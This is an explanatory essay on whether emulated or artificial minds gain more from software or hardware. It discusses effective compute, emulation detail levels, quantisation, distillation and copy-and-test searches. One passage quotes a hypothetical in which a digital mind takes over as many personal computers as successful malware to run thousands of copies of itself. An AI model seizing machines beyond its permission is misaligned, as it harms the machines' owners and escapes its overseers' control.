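# Whether an emulated or artificial mind can be improved mainly through software rather than hardware

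## What counts as software and what counts as hardware in a mind

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. Writers on the subject usually mean either a whole brain emulation or an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has emulated a human brain this way. Engineers design and train AI systems without copying anyone's brain.

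The owner of an emulated or artificial mind can improve its hardware by adding more or faster machinery, or its software by changing the program and the numbers it stores. Human brains are harder to improve in either way. Schooling changes what a brain stores, but slowly, and nobody can add a second cortex. For digital minds, some researchers since 1950 have held that programming matters more than machinery, and others have held the reverse.

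Hardware here means the physical machinery a mind runs on: processors, memory and the links between them. Software means whatever can change while that machinery stays the same, namely algorithms, data structures and parameters.

### Finding one name among a million

A program looking for a name in an unsorted list of a million has to check the names one by one. That takes half a million checks on average, and a million if the name comes last. If the list is alphabetical, the program can start in the middle, see whether the name comes earlier or later, discard the half that can't contain it, and repeat. This never takes more than twenty checks, because halving a million twenty times leaves less than one name.

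The search procedure, whether it checks the names in turn or repeatedly halves the list, is the algorithm. The arrangement of the names in memory is the data structure. The two depend on each other, since halving works only on a sorted list. The program can also use parameters, such as 26 stored numbers, one for each letter, giving the position where names beginning with that letter start. If these numbers are right and the names are spread evenly over the alphabet, the search begins within a stretch of about 38,000 names and needs at most 16 checks. Wrong numbers make the same program search the wrong stretch and find nothing, so changing the parameters can change the result without any change to the code.

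A faster processor shortens each check but doesn't reduce the number of checks. With a million names, the machine would have to run 50,000 times faster to finish the worst-case search of a jumbled list as quickly as that of an ordered one. Sorting those names first takes about 20 million comparisons, so the program makes up for the extra work after about twenty worst-case searches. The advantage of an ordered list grows with its length, from a hundredfold for a thousand names to 50,000-fold for a million. A method whose advantage grows in this way is a scale-dependent algorithm. It makes software gains harder to separate from hardware gains, because the large gain appears only with a big list and a big machine.

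The same parts turn up in both kinds of digital mind.

| | Name search | Trained AI model | Whole brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Checking in turn, or halving | The fixed sequence of calculations that turns input into output, and the training procedure | The equations that update every simulated neuron and synapse at each time step, including the rules for learning |
| Data structure | Jumbled or alphabetical list | Text cut into word fragments, and the store of intermediate results for the text so far | The wiring map: which neuron connects to which |
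| Parameters | 26 starting positions | The weights, which training sets | Synapse strengths and firing thresholds |
| Hardware | Processor and memory | Chips, memory and network links | Chips, memory and network links |

Some cases are borderline. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) distinguished universal machines, which users can reprogram when the task changes, from specialised ones, which they have to replace. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had chips that did only chess. Moravec estimated that they processed moves as fast as a universal computer running at 3 million MIPS (million instructions per second), while the machine's general-purpose power was only a thousand MIPS. Much of Deep Blue's chess method was therefore hardware in the sense used here, because changing it required new chips.

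Model size is also hard to classify, because new values for the existing weights need no new hardware, but extra weights take up memory and add calculation to every step. Training data do not fit neatly under either heading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists compute, algorithms and data as three inputs to AI progress, and its "compute" includes some software and infrastructure as well as chips. If software and hardware are the only two headings, better data belong under software, because their effect is stored in the parameters, and the work of processing them belongs under hardware.

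### Effective compute

Comparing the two inputs takes a common unit. Researchers count compute, the amount of calculation used, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single sum or product of two numbers. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a method that gets to the same benchmark score with half the compute is twice as efficient. Then

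effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency,

with efficiency set to 1 for some reference year. A developer who spends 10^25 FLOP on methods four times as efficient as the reference has 4 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown used the idea in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) to put hardware, spending and algorithms on one graph.

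Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gave it a more exact form. They began from a scaling law, an equation that relates a language model's loss L (how badly it predicts text) to its number of parameters N and the amount of training data D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model can eliminate, and A, B, α and β are constants. On their account, better algorithms make a model act as if N and D were larger. So they replace N with N·e^(α′t) and D with D·e^(β′t), where t is the number of years since the reference year and α′ and β′ are rates of progress they estimate from data. Training takes roughly 6ND operations. Substituting the enlarged N and D gives 6ND·e^((α′+β′)t), which is physical compute times a factor for algorithms. Their estimate leaves out post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after its first stage of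 training.

Gains from hardware and algorithmic efficiency multiply, so their shares of the total gain have to be calculated with logarithms. If hardware grew a hundredfold and algorithmic efficiency tenfold, the total gain would be a thousandfold. Without the hardware growth, 99 per cent of that gain would disappear, and without the algorithmic improvement, 90 per cent would. These figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so they cannot both be shares of one total. On a logarithmic scale, hardware contributed two factors of ten and algorithms one, so their shares are two thirds and one third.

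*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, compiles yearly growth rates that make a realistic example. Computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, or about 11-fold combined. In logarithms, better chips account for 17 per cent of that growth, more spending for 38 per cent and algorithms for 45 per cent. By this reckoning the gains came mainly from hardware, though more from buying chips than from improving them. But the paper's figure for algorithms is cautious, and it also cites an estimate of about 6-fold, which would raise the algorithms' share to about 58 per cent. Whether the gains came mainly from hardware or software therefore depends on the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is poorly measured.

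Effective compute, the product of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, has faults that better measurement won't fix. *GATE* (2025), which describes an economic model of AI automation, lists several of them. An innovation might cut the compute needed by a factor of two in a small model and ten in a huge one, so efficiency is not really a single number. (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the gains, on a logarithmic scale, to scale-dependent changes.) Effective compute also ignores the difference between calculations that can run in parallel and those that must run in sequence. And algorithms may be better at reducing the compute needed for old capabilities than at producing new ones, but effective compute treats the two as the same. *GATE* still uses the concept as a useful simplification. That seems fair, provided nobody assumes that a tenfold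 improvement in algorithms guarantees the same results as ten times the chips.

### Three questions in one

The claim that a mind improves "mainly through software" may be about whether software or hardware produced most of the gains so far, how far a mind could improve if its hardware never changed, or whether the next improvement would cost less through software or hardware.

The name search shows how much software's past gains can differ from those still available. Once somebody has sorted the list, all of the improvement so far has come from software, a 50,000-fold gain on the same machine. But a search needs at least one step, so better software can cut the number of steps by at most another factor of twenty. If the owner wants the search to run twice as fast next year, a new processor may well be the cheapest way to achieve that.

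Other fields of computing have cleaner evidence than AI, because researchers can compare old programs and machines with new ones. Ho and colleagues describe a "time leap" experiment by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, who studied programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle. They ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. The two combinations solved similar numbers of problems, so twenty years of software progress had helped about as much as twenty years of hardware progress. Software contributed more to the speedup on a production-planning benchmark, which ran 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. A US presidential advisory council attributed a factor of about 1,000 to hardware and 43,000 to algorithms, which makes algorithms responsible for 61 per cent of the speedup on a logarithmic scale. Both cases concern narrow problems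 with exact answers, and minds may not follow the same pattern.

The limit on how far software can improve a mind on fixed hardware is harder to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two measures of algorithmic progress: the fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, and the rise in capability for a given compute budget. The second is closer to the question, but several years of rising scores only show that the limit is higher than the latest score.

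*The Price of Progress* (2025) takes the fall in the price of using language models and divides out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining drop, about threefold each year, is its estimate of the algorithms' contribution, which is larger than the hardware's. This estimate measures what customers gained and leaves out what the next threefold drop will cost in researchers' salaries and experiments. Those experiments also use a good deal of compute.

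### Where the claim came from

The software view is as old as the field. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) wrote that "the problem is mainly one of programming". He said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 binary digits of storage to pass for a person in typed conversation, and 10^7 was already practicable. He thought existing machines were probably fast enough, since their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. The program still had to be written, which he estimated would take sixty people fifty years at a thousand digits a day each. As a shortcut, he suggested programming something like a child's mind and then teaching it, which in present terms means writing a simple algorithm and letting experience set the parameters.

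John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, held this position for decades. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he wrote that he thought the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them".

McCarthy's student Moravec disagreed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled working on computer vision in the early 1970s and finding the laboratory's mainframe far too slow for even that one function. He later estimated the computing power needed to match a whole brain, starting from the retina. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, which comes to 1,000 MIPS. The brain is some 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take 100 million MIPS. Moravec expected cheap machines to reach that in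 the 2020s. His estimate in the 1970s had been a hundred times lower.

Moravec argued from history that AI stalled from 1960 to 1990, while researchers' computers stayed near 1 MIPS, and that speech recognition, reading machines and self-driving vehicles arrived once the machines got faster. But Moravec also reported that programs changed over the same years, from rules written by hand to systems that learned from examples. So although the timing fits, it cannot show whether faster hardware or better software caused the progress. In an exchange that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies published alongside the paper, the economist Robin Hanson asked why, if progress follows the computing power of the typical researcher, we shouldn't fire most researchers and give supercomputers to the rest. Moravec's side of the exchange was less purely about hardware than the paper's title suggests.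 Moravec wrote that human intuition takes terabytes of accumulated knowledge, which is software, as well as enormous calculating speed.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge also relied on the hardware trend. It was his main reason in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) for expecting greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030.

Ray Solomonoff, who attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting where AI got its start, thought progress would depend first on software and then on hardware. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) called a general theory of problem solving "the most critical bottleneck" before human-level machines, and thought it could take anywhere from one to fifty years. After that, in Solomonoff's equations, a fixed budget buys artificial computer scientists, their work makes computing cheaper, and the same budget then buys more of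 them. Each machine keeps the program it started with, and only the price of running it changes. If yearly spending would at first buy a tenth of the existing research community, the equations reach infinity in about eleven years, which Solomonoff took as a sign that they stop holding sometime before then.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished what hardware and software could each do for an existing mind. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he pointed out that a human-level AI with unchanged software would think twice as fast on a processor twice as fast. A few more doublings would give "weak superintelligence", with a human's abilities at a much higher speed. In a 2005 postscript, he applied this to emulations and added that changes to an emulation's architecture might produce strong superintelligence, which would be better than a human mind as well as faster.

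### The advantages of a digital mind, sorted

Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) listed the advantages under four headings: hardware, self-improvement, co-operation, and the human handicaps that a digital mind might escape. ("Upload" means an emulation.) Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) reduced the headings to two, in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints.

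The first item on Bostrom's hardware list is processing speed. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second. The second is communication speed. Signals travel along nerve fibres at no more than 120 metres a second, which limits how large a brain can grow and still work as one unit, while optical links carry signals at the speed of light. The third is size. A skull holds somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons, whereas a computer can fill a warehouse. The fourth is storage, since human working memory holds four or five chunks of information at a time. The last item covers reliability, lifespan and the possibility of adding sensors.

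The software list also has five entries. Editability means that an experimenter can change a digital mind's parameters far more easily than a living brain's. Duplicability means that any number of exact copies can be made. Goal coordination follows from duplicability, since copies with one purpose avoid the quarrels of human groups. Each hour, memory sharing would let a billion copies pool what any of them had learned. Bostrom excluded the first emulations from memory sharing because it needs a common format for memories. The fifth entry covers new modules, senses and algorithms, such as a built-in module for engineering that works as effortlessly as human eyesight.

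Duplicability and memory sharing belong on the software list because a program's contents can be copied out, unlike a biological brain's. Both still depend on hardware, however. Bostrom wrote of copies that "fill the available hardware base", and Sotala treated the amount of hardware as the main limit on a population of digital minds. A computer that can run one copy at full speed runs two at half speed, and pooled memories take up storage and bandwidth. Editing also needs hardware if, as Sotala imagined, a mind tests changes on thousands or millions of copies of itself and keeps the changes that work.

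How much a mind gains by copying itself depends heavily on how much computing power it needs. Suppose, using Sotala's figures, that a mind needs 10^13 FLOP per second and takes over as many personal computers as the most successful malware of the time had, each a hundred times faster than the machines of 2012. It could then run 12,000 copies of itself, using about 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP per second in total. The estimates Sotala quotes for emulations begin at 10^18, so the same network could not run a single emulated brain in real time. Copying brings an immediate gain only to a mind small enough to run on spare machines that already exist. Sotala and others call a large supply of such machines a hardware overhang.

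## Making the same mind run on less computation

Programmers can reduce the computation a mind needs without trying to change what it thinks. For an emulation, they can leave out biological detail that doesn't affect its behaviour. For an AI model, they can store its numbers with fewer digits, train a smaller model to imitate it, or save results it would otherwise recalculate. Both kinds of mind also speed up if more of the program can run in parallel.

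### Dropping detail from an emulated brain

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) sorted possible emulations into eleven levels of detail, from models that treat whole brain regions as modules down to quantum interactions between molecules. They estimated the compute for a level by multiplying the number of quantities to simulate by the operations per update and the updates per second. Level 6, for instance, has 10^18 quantities, each needing 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates per second, for a total of 10^25 FLOP per second.

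| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP per second for a human brain in real time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| 4 | Firing of single neurons and the state of their synapses | 10^18 |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in small compartments of each neuron | 10^22 |
| 6 | The same, plus concentrations of about a hundred substances | 10^25 |
| 8 | The same, plus proteins and the states of protein complexes | 10^27 |
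| 10 | Single molecules | 10^43 |

These are order-of-magnitude guesses, and the factors listed for level 4 actually multiply to 10^19. The usual range, 10^18 to 10^25, covers levels 4 to 6, which most participants at a 2007 workshop in Oxford thought an emulation would need. Two thought less detail might be enough. Two others suspected that the first emulations would need level 8 or 9, but that most of a mature emulation could run at level 4 or 5.

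Moving from level 6 to level 4 would cut the computation required by a factor of ten million. Sandberg and Bostrom forecast that a million dollars would buy enough supercomputing power for level 4 in 2019 and for level 6 in 2044, so by their estimates the simplification is equivalent to 25 years of hardware progress.

Neuron models illustrate how a mind could run on less computation. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations describe the electric currents through a neuron's membrane and take about 1,200 operations to simulate a millisecond. In 2003 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich published a two-variable model that reproduces the firing patterns without simulating the physics behind them. It takes 13 operations, about a ninetieth as many. By Izhikevich's own count, it reproduces 21 features of real neurons' behaviour, compared with 19 for Hodgkin–Huxley. A cruder "integrate-and-fire" model takes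 only 5 operations but reproduces just 3 features.

Those counts are for one neuron treated as a single point. Real neurons have branches that may do calculations of their own, and modelling the branches takes a thousand to ten thousand times as much computation per neuron. Some synapses also grow stronger or weaker depending on which of two neurons fired first, with a precision of under 5 milliseconds. A simplified neuron that fires slightly early could therefore look right in a short test and still make the emulation learn the wrong things. Leaving out learning would save more computation, but Sandberg and Bostrom expected this to produce a severely confused mind that could form no lasting memories.

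One proposal is to build a model at the highest possible resolution and simplify it until its behaviour noticeably changes. Nobody can yet do this for a human brain, so the ten-million-fold saving depends on the assumption that some level of biological detail can be left out without losing the mind.

### Matching a brain without copying it

An emulation has to behave like one particular brain. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith asked more generally how much computing power would be enough for a machine to do what brains do, using any program that works. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four kinds of estimate. One adds up the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms. Another scales up from a part of the brain whose work computers can already do, as Moravec did with the retina. The third starts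 from the brain's energy use, and the fourth from its internal communication.

Carlsmith gave most weight to estimates based on the brain's mechanisms, which put the computation needed at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. AI Impacts (2015) estimated about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 from the brain's communication capacity, on the untested assumption that brains and computers have the same ratio of calculation to communication.

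Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is a thousandth of the figure for a level-4 emulation and a ten-billionth of the figure for level 6. The estimates are compatible because a program can match a brain's abilities without preserving anyone's memories or habits. An AI designer can therefore try for the whole saving, while an emulation's owner is limited to the part that leaves the person intact.

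This assumes the right software, which Carlsmith warned may be very hard to create, and enough memory and bandwidth to keep the processors supplied with data. In 2020, a graphics chip costing about $10,000 could do 10^14 FLOP per second. Ten would have reached 10^15 FLOP per second, but nobody had a program to make them do everything a human brain does.

### Quantisation, distillation and caching

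A trained AI model often stores each weight in 16 bits, and quantisation reduces that number. Four bits can distinguish 16 values, so an engineer takes a group of weights, spaces 16 levels evenly across the range they cover, and replaces each weight with the number of the nearest level. The engineer also stores a scale factor for the group, which is used to turn the level numbers back into approximate weights. If the levels are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2, and no weight changes by more than 0.05.

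A model with 70 billion weights shrinks in this way from 140 gigabytes to about 35. It can also run faster, because a chip generating text for one user has to read all the weights from memory for every token (a word or word fragment), and the reading often takes longer than the arithmetic. Reading a quarter as much data could make the chip up to four times as fast. But the rounding errors add up as the calculation passes through the model, and they can change which word it picks when two are almost equally likely. The quantised model is nearly the same mind as the original, and engineers have to test it to measure the difference.

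Distillation copies a mind's behaviour but not its internal workings. Engineers run a large model, the teacher, on a great deal of text and record the probability it gives to each possible next token. They then train a smaller model, the student, to produce the same probabilities. These carry more information than the text alone because they include the tokens the teacher ranks second and third. The student has its own weights and may do worse than the teacher on material unlike its training text.

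A student model is cheaper to run than its teacher because it is smaller. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) estimates running costs from market prices per token, which are roughly proportional to the number of parameters for dense models (those that use every weight for every token). A student with a tenth of the teacher's parameters should then cost about a tenth as much per token, though it saves less on a whole task if it needs more tokens or attempts to finish.

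Caching can reduce a language model's computation without changing its output. To choose the next token, the model compares the current token with all the earlier ones, a step known as attention. This requires certain intermediate numbers for every earlier token. If a program discarded these numbers after each step, it would calculate them for one token, then two, then three, for a total of 500,500 calculations over a text of 1,000 tokens. Storing them reduces the total to 1,000.

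Reducing computation this way uses more memory, and sometimes it is better to save memory by computing more. In 2005 Izhikevich simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain on 27 processors, which had far too little memory to store the network's 10^15 connections. The program recomputed the connections whenever it needed them, and took 50 days to simulate one second. This method wouldn't suit an emulation, because an emulation's wiring has to come from a real brain.

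Companies that sell access to AI models also keep these stored results between requests, and often charge less when a customer sends the same text again. *WorkFactory* (2026) lists October 2026 prices for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max of $2.00 per million tokens of new input and $0.25 per million tokens of cached input. At those prices, having the model read a 100,000-token document for ten separate questions would cost about 43 cents instead of $2.00. One provider of another model, GLM-5.2, charged 6 cents for new input and 5.9 cents for cached input. The discounts are therefore a poor guide to how much computation sellers avoid.

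Engineers can also speed up attention. A text of 10,000 tokens has about 50 million pairs to compare. A simple program writes the result for each pair to the chip's main memory and reads it back later. A faster one processes the text in blocks small enough for the chip's quick internal memory and keeps running totals, so it never has to store all the results. The answer is the same apart from rounding. Another approach compares each token with only the previous 1,000, which leaves fewer than 10 million pairs, but the model may then miss something from the start of the text.

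### The falling price of a fixed test score

The market price of AI of a given ability has fallen quickly, though these techniques are only part of the reason. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, reported results from the research group Epoch AI, which looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

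Scoring 75 per cent on one test of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge extra for a new ability before competition brings the price down.

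They also calculate that AI has become cheaper six times as fast as computing power did. If computing power had kept getting cheaper at its old rate, it would account for about a sixth of the fall in AI's price, measured on a logarithmic scale. But the data on computing prices end in 2001, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026).

*The Price of Progress* estimates that better algorithms bring a threefold gain each year. This estimate uses a more recent figure for hardware, a fall of 30 per cent a year in the cost of a given amount of performance. At that rate, cheaper chips account for about 14 per cent of the 13-fold fall. The other 86 per cent can't all come from better models, because it includes changes in profit margins. To reduce that problem, the paper bases its threefold estimate on models that anyone can download and run, since competition should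 keep their prices close to the cost of running them. On the science test, their price for a given score fell 4.6-fold a year, with about three quarters of the fall due to better software and about a quarter to cheaper chips. The 90 per cent interval for the software's part is wide, from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold a year.

Very little of this came from price cuts to existing models. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tracked the list prices of thousands of models from January 2025 to July 2026. The price of any one model fell by only about 7 per cent a year, while the price of a given level of capability fell by about 40 per cent a year, entirely because more capable models entered the market at prices similar to those of older ones. Zhu's 40 per cent rate is far lower than Epoch's, partly because Zhu covers the whole range of models on sale, while Epoch tracks the cheapest model that reaches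 a given score.

So when customers pay less for the same ability, they have usually switched to a different mind. List prices can hide savings, though, because a company can quantise a model, leave its price unchanged and keep the difference. Zhu also found no clear fall in the price of a completed task, but the token counts per task came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026.

### Spreading the work over many processors

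A program can also run faster without doing any less work, if more processors share it. Sotala gives the standard formula, Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of a program's work can run in parallel, then n processors speed it up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

Suppose a job needs 100 hours on one processor, and 5 of those hours have to run in sequence. A thousand processors finish the other 95 hours' work in about 6 minutes, but the whole job still takes a little over 5 hours, a speed-up of about 20. Adding 9,000 more processors makes it only 2 per cent faster. If a programmer instead rewrites the program so that only 1 of the 100 hours has to run in sequence, the original thousand processors finish in about 1.1 hours, a speed-up of about 91.

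The same arithmetic limits how much a simpler neuron model can speed up a simulation. In 2006, researchers simulated 22 million detailed neurons on one of IBM's Blue Gene supercomputers, and each second of activity took 5,942 seconds to calculate. Sandberg and Bostrom report that most of the computation was for the synapses, so neuron equations that needed one-ninetieth of the computation would alone have less than doubled the speed. A simulation of 8 million Izhikevich neurons on another Blue Gene ran at a tenth of real speed, but its programmers had also improved the synapse calculations and bundled the messages between processors. The two networks were too different to compare speeds directly, but the second shows that computation has to be reduced in every demanding part of the program.

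Some of a mind's steps must run in sequence, however the software is written. At human speed, a level 5 emulation updates its neurons 10,000 times a second, and each update depends on the last. At a thousand times human speed, it would have 100 nanoseconds for each update. Light travels 30 metres in that time, so a computer that filled a large warehouse couldn't send a signal from one end to the other before the next update was due.

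### Faster and smarter

A mind that runs a thousand times faster does a year's thinking in under nine hours, but it is less obvious whether that makes it more intelligent. Like Bostrom, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter distinguished speed from intelligence. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) used "speed explosion" for a rapid increase in computing resources and "intelligence explosion" for a rapid increase in intelligence to far beyond the human level.

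Hutter imagined a society of emulated people in a virtual world, and asked whether they could feel an explosion if everything in it sped up uniformly. They could not, because their clocks, conversations and thoughts would all speed up together. People outside would see inventions arrive faster and faster. For a while they could record events and study them in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. The speedup would make the society far more capable as measured by outside clocks, but nobody in it would have improved at anything as measured by their own.

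Speed therefore helps most when someone else sets the deadline. Even a small advantage adds up. Sotala points out that a mind running 10 per cent faster than an equally skilled rival gains more than an extra month each year. It can read more, write longer programs and react sooner in an emergency, but it can't speed up a cell culture or a clinical trial.

Extra speed also helps little with some purely mental problems. If each chess position offers about 30 legal moves, a program that checks every possibility needs 900 times as many checks to look one move further ahead for each player. A machine a thousand times faster lets it look only about that much further ahead in the same time. Speeding up a mind that uses the wrong method only makes it fail sooner, like the name search with wrong starting positions.

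A fast mind can still use some of its speed to get better answers. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem at each attempt, and the attempts are independent. If it can make twenty attempts in the time a slower mind takes for one, its chance of finding a solution rises to 64 per cent, provided it can recognise the right answer. Extra attempts don't help with a problem it has no chance of solving at any attempt.

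Extra processors can also broaden a mind's thinking without speeding it up. Sotala suggests they could work like a larger working memory, letting a mind follow more trains of thought at once and weigh more considerations in a decision. That is closer to making the mind smarter, but it requires software that can use the extra capacity.

AI developers have already spent much of the saving from cheaper computation on using more of it for each question. The price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, but *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running a whole benchmark stayed level or rose, because newer models were larger and reasoned at greater length.

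## Changing the parameters and structure of an emulated brain

Reducing the computation an emulation needs might let it do the same things sooner or more cheaply, but improving its abilities would require changing the parameters or wiring copied from the original brain. Koene (2011) called emulation the most conservative way to put a mind on a computer, because it reproduces what a brain does without redesigning it. But Koene also pointed out that an emulation gives access to every operation underlying a mind, which would let experimenters try changes gradually. If a change went wrong, they could restore a saved copy, which surgeons cannot do with a biological brain.

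### Copying, altering and testing

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described how an experimenter might make thousands or millions of copies of an emulation, treat each one differently and test them all. The best performers would become the template for the next round, and the experimenter would delete the rest to free their hardware.

The alterations could imitate almost anything that changes a living brain, including drugs, brain surgery and genetic changes, which are Shulman's examples. In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom suggested adding neurons to one area of the cortex, or making the neurons there more or less excitable. A program can set a neuron's excitability with a single number, such as the voltage at which it fires. Lowering that threshold from −50 to −51 millivolts lets slightly weaker input set the neuron off, and a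 few lines of code can make that change in a hundred million neurons. Adding neurons is harder, because somebody has to decide which existing cells each new one connects to. Like extra weights in an AI model, new neurons also need more hardware.

Experimenters can change only what the emulation includes. At level 5 of Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, they could easily simulate a drug that blocks one type of ion channel. At level 4, which leaves out ion channels, they would first have to work out how the drug affects neurons' firing. A level 4 emulation needs less computing power but gives them fewer things to adjust.

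Some of Shulman's proposals leave the brain's design unchanged. An owner could save an emulation's state at regular intervals, find the moment when it was working best, and start a copy from that moment for every short task. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on jobs of under an hour, because people lose so much of the day to tiredness, distraction and boredom. An owner could also teach many copies by different methods and keep those that learned the most.

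Sotala discussed editing out boredom and fatigue directly, but saw a danger in letting a mind change its own motives. An emulation distressed by the deaths of its friends might give itself the delusion that they were still alive, and would then see no reason to reverse the change.

An experimenter who deliberately alters an emulation knows exactly what changed and can make the same change in another copy. Learned skills are harder to transfer. In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Robin Hanson argued that once copies have adapted to different tasks, there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind that has all their skills. But Shulman expected some deliberate changes to work only because of peculiarities of the mind they were tested on, so these might not transfer to emulations of other people.

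Shulman also expected most alterations to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill. A search with a million copies could therefore create hundreds of thousands of damaged minds. Shulman considered such a search feasible only if the experimenters could delete these minds. Much of Shulman's paper is about groups of emulations that would accept deletion for the good of the group.

### Adding a mental module

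A larger step would be to give an emulation an ability that no human brain has. Sotala discussed this in terms of mental modules, parts of a mind that each specialise in one kind of information. Psychologists have proposed that humans have modules for language, number and face recognition, among many others. A specialised module can outperform a general method because it uses regularities in its own problem, as the halving search uses alphabetical order.

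Sotala's most detailed example came from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who imagined a "codic cortex" that would perceive computer programs the way the visual cortex perceives objects. A blue cup reflects different light at noon than under a yellow lamp, but people see it as blue both times because the visual system picks out what stays the same. A codic cortex would do this for code. For example, one program might list the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each the sum of the two before it) by keeping the last two numbers and adding them repeatedly, while another works out each number by calling itself to find the two earlier ones. Someone with a codic cortex would see at a glance that the two programs do the same thing. No method can determine this for every possible pair of programs, so the module would have to rely on regularities in the code people actually write.

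Engineers could not realistically produce a module as complicated as a visual cortex by testing random changes on copies of an emulation. They would have to design or train the module and then connect it to the rest of the brain. To connect it, they would need to find the neurons that carry the relevant information, learn what their firing patterns represent, and send back patterns that the brain can use. An emulation could avoid this work by running an ordinary program and reading the results on a virtual screen, much as people do now. A module would be worth the effort only if perceiving the answers directly made the emulation think much faster or better.

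Sotala thought that a mind able to design its own modules might eventually outperform biological minds in every field, even with no hardware advantage. A module for designing modules would then be especially valuable. But this depends on the mind understanding itself well enough to design them. Sotala expected that to be easier for an AI than for an emulation of a brain that nobody fully understands, because engineers can build an AI to be understood, and it might even be able to read its own design documents.

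### How much a search could gain

Experimenters who don't understand the brain can still search for improvements by testing random changes on copies of it. A simple calculation shows roughly how much extra copies help. Suppose each copy receives one random change, and the effects on ability follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero. About two thirds of the effects lie within one standard deviation of zero, and larger ones quickly become rare. The table gives the expected gain of the highest-scoring copy, in standard deviations.

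| Copies tested | Gain if the test measures ability perfectly | Gain if scores correlate 0.5 with ability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.4 |

When the test is imperfect, the top copy's score is partly due to luck. If scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the ability being tested, the expected gain is half what a perfect test would give. Testing a million copies instead of a thousand takes a thousand times as much hardware, or a thousand times as long, and increases the expected gain by only half.

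A more accurate test can produce the same improvement with far less testing. If the test's errors are random, giving it four times and averaging the scores raises their correlation with actual ability from 0.5 to about 0.76. Picking the best of a thousand copies tested four times each would then gain about as much as picking the best of a million tested once, with 4,000 tests instead of a million. Repeating the test doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing, such as quick answers when the job needs careful ones.

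Assuming an average effect of zero is optimistic if, as Shulman expected, most changes do harm. Suppose instead that the average change lowers ability by two standard deviations. With the imperfect test, the top scorer among a thousand copies would typically be 0.4 standard deviations worse than the original mind, although it would score 4.5 higher. Retesting that copy would reveal the mistake. Searching a million copies would bring a real gain of only 0.4 standard deviations.

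In this example, experimenters who knew enough about the brain to raise the average change to zero would gain two standard deviations, while using a thousand times as many copies would gain only 0.8. So knowing which changes to try helps more than a very large increase in hardware.

Repeating the search also works better than testing more copies at once. If the average effect of a change is zero and the imperfect test is used, ten rounds of a thousand copies, each starting from the previous winner, would gain about 16 standard deviations. Testing all 10,000 copies in one round would gain 1.9. The larger figure assumes that the gains add up and that good changes are as easy to find in the tenth round as in the first. The rounds also have to run in sequence, and a change in how a mind learns might need months of the copy's experience to show its full effect.

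All these gains are multiples of one standard deviation, and nobody has measured how much that is worth in a human brain. The top scorer among a million copies gains 2.4 per cent if one standard deviation is worth 1 per cent of a mind's output, and 24 per cent if it is worth 10 per cent. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which biologists changed one thing in an animal and then tested its memory.

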